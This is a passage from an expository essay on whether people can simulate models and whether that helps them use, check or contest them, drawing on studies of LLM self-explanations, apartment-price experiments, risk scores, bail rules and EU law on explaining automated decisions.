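The measures are harder to apply when the output is a longer text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording.

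### Following a model through changed questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison. They also suspected that the results depend on how researchers change the questions. They had three language models write new questions, and they also made four kinds of change based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation (be informative, truthful, relevant and clear).

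The study's 28 volunteers were all university students, and most used language models frequently. They answered questions about the behaviour of a "robot", which was in fact GPT-4. They saw a yes-or-no question, the robot's answer and a changed version of the question. They then guessed the robot's answer to the changed question, said how confident they were and gave their reasons. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation. The study used 50 original questions with seven changed versions of each, and both kinds of explanation.

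| Type of change | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New premise | a visit by the king of France → a visit by a president, if France had one instead | 36% | 40% |
| Related word | a car → a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Different quantity | all birds → some birds | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | an animal as a pet → the same, given that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
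| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, accuracy was only two points higher with the explanations, and Hong and Roth report no significance test. With 700 predictions in each phase, the margin of error would be about five points if the predictions were independent. Comparing the same questions in both phases could narrow that margin, but part of any gain might come from seeing a question twice. These figures are too weak to establish Hong and Roth's conclusion that self-explanations consistently help people predict the model.

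Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Their written reasons suggest why the explanations sometimes failed. People could predict the answer to a changed question when the explanation stated a criterion that still applied, but they had to guess when the change involved a condition the explanation didn't mention. Some participants changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous.

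When Hong and Roth used language models as simulators on a larger set of questions, explanations seemed to help the models far more than they helped people. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. Much of the gain came from the models declining less often.

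For example, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. When GPT-4.1 was given explanations that GPT-4 had produced after answering, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, partly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 75%. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84% to 89%. On the questions that people had also answered, the language models' guesses matched people's guesses only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

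Studies that use only language models as simulators also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from ordinary models' explanations of unusual behaviour.

### What the successful cases have in common

In the human studies with a comparison group, explanations raised accuracy by about 8 to 21 points in the successful cases and by a few points or not at all in the others. Model size does not explain the difference. Colin and colleagues' heat maps helped people predict large image networks, while Arora and colleagues' word weights didn't help them predict a linear model.

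A better account may be that explanations help when people can apply what they learn from one input to the next. Snow looks much the same in every photograph, and a column in a table of incomes means the same thing for every person, so someone who learns how such a feature affects the output can immediately use that knowledge on other inputs. But a word that mattered in one film review may not appear in the next, or may have a different effect beside other words. This account would also explain why a list of words that recur across hotel reviews helped people edit those reviews, and why GPT-4's explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that fitted the new question. However, these studies differ in many other ways, and none varied this property alone.

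## Do people who can simulate a model use it better?

Most of the experiments on explanations tested only how well people could predict the model's output. A loan officer who works with a model instead sees both the application and the output, and must decide whether to follow the model or overrule it. Many people assume that someone who can simulate the model will make this decision better.

It isn't obvious that people who can simulate a model use it better. By the time the officer decides, the computer has already run the model and shown the output, so being able to simulate it can only help indirectly, for example by showing the officer which facts the model leaves out. Psychologists who study decisions call one version of this the broken leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a person has a leg in a full-length cast should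 ignore the prediction for that person. Someone who knows the model's inputs can see that they don't include broken legs.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

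price = $350,000 × (number of bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

A second version added six features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Some participants saw the two-feature version and others saw the eight-feature version. Within each group, some saw the coefficients (the numbers that multiply the features) and others saw only which features the model used. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

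The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Those with a model first studied ten apartments, along with the model's predictions and the real prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the average results from the 2021 version of the paper for the first ten of these new apartments, which were ordinary.

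| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
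| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the two coefficients were clearly the best at simulating the model. But most of them can't have done the sum, since anyone who did it correctly would have had a rounding error of at most $50,000. People who saw eight coefficients did worst, although they had enough information to calculate the prediction exactly. They would have done better to ignore the coefficients and guess from the ten examples, as the groups with hidden coefficients had to.

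But people who could simulate the model better did not use it better. The model's error on these ten apartments averaged about $180,000, and people would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions. Those who saw the two coefficients did not follow the predictions significantly more closely than those who were given a hidden model with eight features, and their estimates were no more accurate. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

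### Two apartments with too many bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted about $1.2 million and the eight-feature model about $1.1 million. Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both models predicted about $1.5 million.

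Nobody had ever sold apartment 12, so there was no real price to compare estimates with, but the researchers were confident that the model's prediction of $1.5 million was far too high. The two groups that saw the model's coefficients gave average estimates of $1.38 million and $1.48 million. The two groups that didn't see them gave averages of $1.25 million and $1.36 million, significantly further from the model's prediction. So people who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its mistake.

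The result for apartment 11 was less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but estimates were further from the real price when people could see the coefficients. People with no model did better on this apartment than any group that had one.

In a second experiment, 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten, in case unfamiliar New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

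The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

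Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000 has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Again, people who saw the two coefficients did not follow the model significantly more than people who saw the hidden eight-feature model. But this time, seeing the coefficients did not make people significantly worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

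Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. One was information overload. People faced with a screen full of coefficients might not notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, they had already looked at each apartment without the coefficients. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still in view. Those who had simulated the model well for apartment 12 had just written down a price that was far too high. Those who couldn't see the coefficients tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower price.

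The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these explanations. All participants saw the two-feature model, and they no longer guessed its prediction, which removed that anchor. For the unusual apartments, half saw a warning in red to take the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed significantly closer to the model's overly high predictions than people who didn't see them. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

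This shows that the effect can occur without people anchoring on their own simulation. The result is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it. The experiment did not measure what people looked at, and a model with visible coefficients may also seem more carefully reasoned, an impression that an explicit warning could counteract. If too many numbers were the cause, people should also have been much worse at correcting the eight-feature model's mistakes than the two-feature model's, but the number of features had no strong effect on this in the earlier experiments. The evidence for overload is better on ordinary apartments, where the group that saw eight coefficients made the largest errors both in simulating the model and in estimating prices.

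### Supervising predictions and auditing a model

The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee, $2.50 in the first experiment, regardless of their accuracy. An estate agent would probably notice without a warning that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, and someone with money at stake might check more carefully. The study also covered only one kind of model in one market. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ with other users, models and tasks.

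Anyone could also recognise the mistakes from the facts on the screen, without knowing anything about the model. This gave the groups with hidden coefficients a fair chance of spotting them, and it made attention to the apartment more important than knowledge of the model. If a model failed on apartments that looked ordinary, perhaps because it gave too much weight to the distance from a school, people with hidden coefficients would have had much less evidence of the mistake.

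More importantly, the participants had to check single predictions, not read the model and say where it would go wrong. The researchers did that when they designed the experiment. They saw that the model would keep adding $350,000 per bathroom even if nothing else about the apartment changed, and invented apartment 12 to exploit this. They say that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule also judged it in advance, with time to think, rather than checking one patient's prediction after another.

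The apartment experiments are therefore evidence against showing the coefficients to every user on the assumption that this can only help, but they don't contradict the case for readable models in an audit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them, having users make their own estimate first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases, a job that people who saw the coefficients did badly.

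### Learning where a model fails

The participants needed to know when the model was wrong, which is different from knowing what it would output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this knowledge separately. They call the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A loan model's error boundary separates the applicants it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, and it can look entirely different from the model's decision boundary, which separates the applicants it approves from those it refuses.

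The experiment was a game about an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes went past, and an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

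The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so players could not learn to do the task themselves. They could only earn money by learning when to trust Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. A player who learned this could get a perfect score without being able to predict any of Marvin's recommendations.

The pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose Marvin is right about 80% of objects. If the errors are random, a player who accepts every recommendation breaks even and can't learn anything that would improve on that. If Marvin is wrong only about small circles, which make up the other 20%, a player who knows this can accept only the other recommendations and earn 4 cents on 80% of objects, or 3.2 cents per object on average.

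Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove those who were not really trying. Players got better with practice. One first learned to distrust the model on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour made no difference. Players scored higher when one combination of two properties described the model's errors than when two such combinations were needed. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible properties, because players had more patterns to consider.

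Players also coped with some randomness in Marvin's errors. When he was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern, but always right about the rest, the share of players making the best choice rose over time. But when he was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, this share stayed close to half. This may be partly because even players who had found the pattern had little to gain from accepting his recommendations on the other objects. With a 15% chance of error, accepting one earns only 1 cent on average, instead of 4.

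Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for users to learn. They also cite their earlier finding that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make a team perform worse if the new model fails on inputs where users have learned to trust the old one.

The game made learning much easier than it usually is at work, because players found out immediately whether they had been right to trust Marvin. A loan officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so the officer could follow a bad pattern of refusals for years. Excluding the weakest players probably also made people look better at learning the patterns than they are.

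*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports similar evidence from a more natural task, in which people who won more often when playing with an AI agent also had better estimates of its abilities. This may be because winning taught them about the agent, not because better estimates helped them win. The paper proposes that people need to analyse how the system behaves as well as understand the underlying technology.

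Users may not have to discover the errors for themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. For example, developers might tell a loan officer that a lending model often misjudges people who have just returned to work. The officer would then know which applications to check, though the description would not help anyone calculate a score.

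### What people expect of language models

Unlike Marvin, which did one job and failed in one way, a language model can be given countless jobs, and a person usually has to decide which to give it after seeing it do only a few. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people judge from those few what else the model can do. They use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly.

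In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may reasonably give it single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers. The user of the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

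The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision. A BERT model trained on these judgements predicted fairly well when people would revise their estimates (AUC 0.81). It predicted that they would do so more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

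Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of people to see how well human expectations matched what eight language models could do. They scored each expectation as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α says how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. With α = 1, the score suits someone who uses the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits someone who uses it only when at least 99% sure.

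With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The scores better support a simpler conclusion, which is that people's predicted expectations were a poor guide to any model's mistakes, and GPT-4 was hardly different. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A score between 0.38 and 0.39 means that they expected a correct answer with a little over 60% confidence on the questions the model got wrong. This was true of all eight models, and the best and worst scores differed by only 0.013.

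Even this may underestimate people, because the test used random pairs of questions, and seeing the answer to one mostly didn't change what people expected on the other. The test therefore largely measured what people believed about an unnamed language model before they had useful evidence about it. Someone who has worked with one model for months has far more to go on. In one case where people predicted badly, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions some football players ended up in after swapping places, then failed on an almost identical question. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the second would be right, as they probably would have with a human who had answered the first correctly.

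All eight models are now obsolete, and their successors make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but users may still be unable to foresee the mistakes that remain. Researchers still know little about how the pattern of errors affects people's work with AI. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns.

### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

To decide when to rely on a model, people need to recognise where it is likely to be wrong. Forward simulation is a weak measure of this skill, because people can score well by predicting the model's mistakes even if they don't know that these are mistakes. A participant who correctly calculates the model's prediction of $1.5 million for apartment 12 gets full marks whether or not they realise that nobody would pay that much.

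The clerk who applies the loan model without knowing what its letters stand for is the extreme case of this gap. The apartment experiments show a milder one. People who saw the two coefficients predicted their model's output with 45% less error than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, but their own price estimates were just as far from the real prices.

Being able to simulate a model can still help people find its errors, if they also know something about the right answers and compare them with the model's outputs. None of these studies measured both skills in the same people, so it is unclear how often people who are good at simulating a model are also good at finding its errors. Researchers could find out by asking participants in the usual test to predict the model's output and then say whether it will be correct. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this would still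 be a simplified task, but it would be closer to the real one.

Once somebody has worked out that Marvin is wrong about small circles, a program can apply that rule more reliably than any player. A person supervising individual predictions therefore has a lasting advantage only when they have information the computer lacks, such as that the customer has a broken leg.

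## When must people be able to apply or check a model themselves?

A loan officer who supervises a model already has its output, but some people, such as doctors who add up points at a bedside, have to produce it themselves. Others have to dispute an output that has already led to them being denied a loan or their freedom. Human simulation seems most necessary in these two uses, and the question for each is whether a computer would work as well.

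### A seizure score with six items

Doctors, courts and lenders have used point scores for nearly a century. A panel of experts often chose the points, or a statistician rounded the weights of a larger model. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) present RiskSLIM, a method that learns the points directly from data. They used it with Massachusetts General Hospital to build 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Doctors use such estimates to decide who needs further monitoring and which drugs to prescribe.

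The data came from 5,427 recordings of brain activity (EEGs) at 41 hospitals. About one recording in eight preceded a seizure.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| One of three named patterns, such as slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
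| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The doctor adds up the points and reads off the risk:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, once a second, with sharp activity on top. That scores three points, which means a 50% risk of seizure. Without the earlier seizure, the risk would be 27%. If the waves came more than twice a second, it would be 73%.

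The second table replaces the formula risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − total)), in which each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. Because the size of each point affects the odds this way, rounding the weights of an existing model can distort its risk estimates. Developers often scale the weights up before rounding so that small ones don't become zero. Doubling everything in the exponent would keep patients in the same order, but a patient with a true risk of 73% would appear to have a risk of 88%.

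Ustun and Rudin measured this damage on records of people released from prison, using scores with at most five items. After scaling and rounding, the predicted risk of rearrest differed from the observed rate by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for RiskSLIM. The AUCs were almost the same (0.692 and 0.699), so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

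RiskSLIM avoids it by considering only whole-number points from the start. It searches for the points that minimise

prediction error + C × number of items used

where C is a small number that the developers choose. They can add other requirements. For 2HELPS2B, the doctors wanted at most six items and no known risk factor that lowered the score. The search is NP-hard, but on six public datasets the program found good scores within 20 minutes and proved that two of them were the best possible under the restrictions. Such a proof is useful when a score performs badly, because the developers then know that their restrictions are to blame.

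In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819, and its predicted risks were off by 2.7 points on average. The doctors asked for a version with four items that were easier to check, and that version had a lower AUC of 0.801. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, researchers have since validated 2HELPS2B in intensive care and emergency patients.

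A phone could add up the points just as well as a doctor, and Ustun and Rudin refer readers to MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, for many such scores. Recognising the patterns in the EEG is the difficult part, and it takes neurologists extensive training. Because the score has only six items, they don't have to look for dozens of others, and this would save them the same effort if a computer did the sum. Ustun and Rudin also say that users of a short score can override it in an informed way, but the apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that seeing a model's weights is enough for this.

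### Deciding who has to pay bail

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant without conditions or to set bail, a sum of money meant to ensure that the defendant comes back to court. Many defendants can't pay and wait in jail. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied whether judges could do better with a rule simple enough to apply in their heads. Their general method has three steps:

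1. **Select.** Starting with no features, add the most useful one at each step until there are k.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to those features, with an L1 penalty.
3. **Round.** Multiply the weights so that the largest is M, then round each to the nearest whole number.

For bail, they skipped the first step and chose two features that were already known to predict whether someone will miss a court date. With M set to 10, they obtained these points:

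| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One possible rule releases everybody who scores below 10.5. Under this rule, a 28-year-old who has missed one court date scores 10 and is released, while a 24-year-old with the same record scores 12 and has to pay bail.

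Jung and colleagues tested the rule on 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. The researchers estimated that the rule would release 84%, with 13.6% missing a date, and that about half as many people would have to pay bail. A random forest that used 64 features did almost exactly as well as the two-feature score at every release threshold.

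These are estimates because nobody knows what defendants would have done if judges had released them without bail instead of setting it. The researchers estimated those outcomes with a statistical model, which could be wrong if judges noticed things that the records leave out. To see how much this could matter, they assumed a hidden trait that triples a defendant's odds of release and either triples the odds of missing court or cuts them to a third. This typically changed the estimates by only about one percentage point. That is more than the 0.3-point rise in missed court dates, so the rule might do slightly worse or better than the judges on that measure, but it would still release far more people.

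The third step is the scaling and rounding that Ustun and Rudin warn about. It does little harm here because the court only compares the score with a threshold. A doctor choosing a drug needs an accurate estimate of the risk itself, so the same method would be a poor choice for 2HELPS2B.

Jung and colleagues then applied all three steps to 22 public datasets, leaving out tasks such as image recognition that people could not plausibly learn from the listed features. Scores with at most five features and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 0.87. Logistic regression with every feature did about as well, and random forests reached 0.92. To explain why such crude scores lose so little, the researchers treated a simple score as the full model's score plus random noise. If the full scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each of the two groups, then

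AUC of simple score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) ÷ √(1 + γ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each group. If the full model has an AUC of 0.90 and γ is 0.5, the simple score has an AUC of 0.85. Even when the noise varies as much as the scores do, the AUC is still 0.82.

The rule beat the judges largely because it treats similar people alike. The judges saw similar cases, but some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges also released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older ones who had missed one.

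A computer would apply a card of points at least as consistently as a judge, and it could also run the random forest. Jung and colleagues think people are more likely to adopt rules they can apply in their heads, but they did not test whether judges would follow the card. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes two findings that suggest judges might. Simple decision trees with a few cues accurately modelled British judges' bail decisions, and military officers trained in simple rules decided as accurately as those trained in more complex methods. People can evidently work with such rules, but judges with a computer in the courtroom don't have to apply them themselves.

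### A wrong entry on a form

A correct model still gives a wrong output if somebody types in a wrong input, and running it again on the same input repeats the error. Rudin has argued since 2019 that a short score makes these errors easier to catch, because the person being scored can check every entry and redo the sum.

She criticizes COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 pieces of information to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend. If clerks get each entry wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. With two entries, as in the bail rule, about 2% of forms will.

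In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported the case of a New York prisoner who was up for parole and had received a high COMPAS score. He discovered that an official had answered one question about him incorrectly. But the company behind COMPAS kept the model's weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the answer had affected his score, and the parole board refused to release him.

With the bail rule, he could have shown the effect of an error in seconds. If a clerk wrongly records one missed court date for a 24-year-old who has never missed any, the score is 12 instead of 6, and the defendant has to pay bail. Anyone with the table of points can show the judge this.

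However, the prisoner found the wrong answer by reading the form, even though he couldn't simulate COMPAS. He needed a second run with the answer corrected, which anybody with access to the program could have provided. Secrecy was therefore a bigger obstacle than complexity. The length of the form also matters, because people are more likely to check two entries carefully than 130, even if a computer does all the arithmetic.

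### The right to contest a decision

European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on what the explanation must contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

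An expert appointed by a court in Vienna said that CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year, to check that the information was accurate. With this information, CK could have stepped through the calculation, as Lipton's definition of simulatability requires.

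The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that people have a right to understand the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The judges added that a company must explain even a complicated system.

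This kind of explanation closely resembles the answer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation test, except that the company can work it out and tell the person. The company can do this for any model by running the model on changed data. The smallest change that would alter the decision may be hard to find for a neural network, but the company only has to report changes that help the person understand the decision. The law therefore doesn't require a model that CK could simulate. It also doesn't rule out giving people a short table of points, since the objection was to formulas too complex for people to follow.

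Lipton suggested in 2016 that an explanation can support a challenge only if it makes claims that someone could disprove and there is a way to change the decision if they do. "You would have got the contract if our records showed no unpaid bill" meets the first condition because CK can look for proof that she paid, whereas "equal weighting" contains no claim she could disprove.

CK would still have to trust the company's account of its own model unless she could do the sum herself and check the account against her result. The judgment provides another way to check a model that is too large for this or is secret. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access because a trade secret is involved. An authority with the model could run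 it and check whether the explanation is true.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a related right. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers systems listed in the law's Annex III, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). Unlike CK's right, which concerned fully automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to disclose the model or use one that people can simulate.

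It is unclear whether this right can be used yet. Amendments published in July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it directly, but the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies, and the employer could reply that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

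### What a phone could do instead

Nearly everyone who might use a point score has a phone that can add. People also make mistakes when they calculate by hand, as many of Slack and colleagues' participants did even with worksheets. Doctors probably make fewer mistakes with point scores, because whole numbers are much easier to work with than the decimals and exponentials on those worksheets, but using a phone would avoid these mistakes.

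Another disadvantage of simple rules is that people may be able to exploit them. Lipton gives the example of the American credit score from the company FICO, which uses logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. One of its inputs is a person's debt ratio. Someone can improve this ratio by repeatedly asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, without becoming better able to repay a loan. FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores, and both publish advice on how to raise them. If many people manipulate their scores, the scores may stop predicting who will repay.

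How serious gaming is depends mainly on what the score counts. A defendant can't become older to avoid bail, and one who turns up to court to keep a clean record is doing what the court wants. Complexity protects a credit score from gaming only while applicants don't know what would change it. The Court of Justice's approach might encourage lenders to tell refused applicants, for example, that a lower debt ratio would have led to approval. That can help applicants contest the decision, but it also shows them how to game the model, even if they never see the formula.

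A lender could also give applicants a program that lets them change their details and see what a complex model would decide. Kim and Doshi-Velez point out that outsiders can investigate a model this way without seeing its internals, and that anyone can run the system on any case if the developer releases the code and the software it needs. Developers can also guarantee how some models behave, for example by building a credit model in which a higher income always raises the score if everything else stays the same. An applicant can rely on this without calculating anything.

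Such a program would have shown the New York prisoner how much the wrong answer mattered. But if the lender or the prison runs it, the person has to trust that it contains the same model that was used for the decision. An independent auditor with a copy of the model could check this, if the person can find an auditor and the company cooperates. With a published point score, CK could have added up her own points and compared the total with the one in her refusal letter.

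## What does a scientist gain from following a model without calculating?

Borrowers and defendants want to check decisions made about them using a model, but scientists usually run a model to find out how some part of nature behaves. Many theories have equations that nobody can solve on paper, so since the 1940s scientists have used computers to work out the consequences. They call this computer simulation, which is a confusing name here because a human-simulatable model is one whose output a person can work out unaided. Scientists can predict the weather days ahead this way, but nobody can follow all the calculations. Philosophers of science were arguing about whether this matters before Lipton or Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote about interpretability.

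Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls such a process epistemically opaque. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", roughly every step that matters to whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. The loan model is opaque to an applicant only until the lender publishes its weights. A climate model that takes a quadrillion operations to run stays opaque to everyone even if its code is public, because checking one operation a second would take about 32 million years.

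Large teams of scientists already produce results that no single member can check in full, but somebody has usually checked each part. By contrast, no group of people could in practice reproduce or understand most computer simulations. Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. They compared an ordinary pendulum, whose equations people can handle on paper, with a double pendulum, whose equations need a computer. The terms mean the same in both sets of equations, so Frigg and Reiss saw no difference in how the two models relate to the world. Humphreys answered that solving the double pendulum's equations on paper would remove the opacity, so the need for a computer does make a difference.

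His broader question, which he calls the anthropocentric predicament, is how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. In a completely automated science, nobody would need to allow for human limits. For now, people and machines do science together, so scientists have to build models that suit both.

### Seeing which way the result will go

A complete record of a model's run may not help a scientist understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer following every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg wrote that this would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and he asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

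Doshi-Velez and Kim count scientific understanding as a case of incompleteness because nobody can fully specify it. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks nevertheless proposed a criterion for recognising part of it, which *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses in its review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. By this criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A theory may also be intelligible in other ways, and whether it meets this criterion depends partly on the scientists' skills, so the same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

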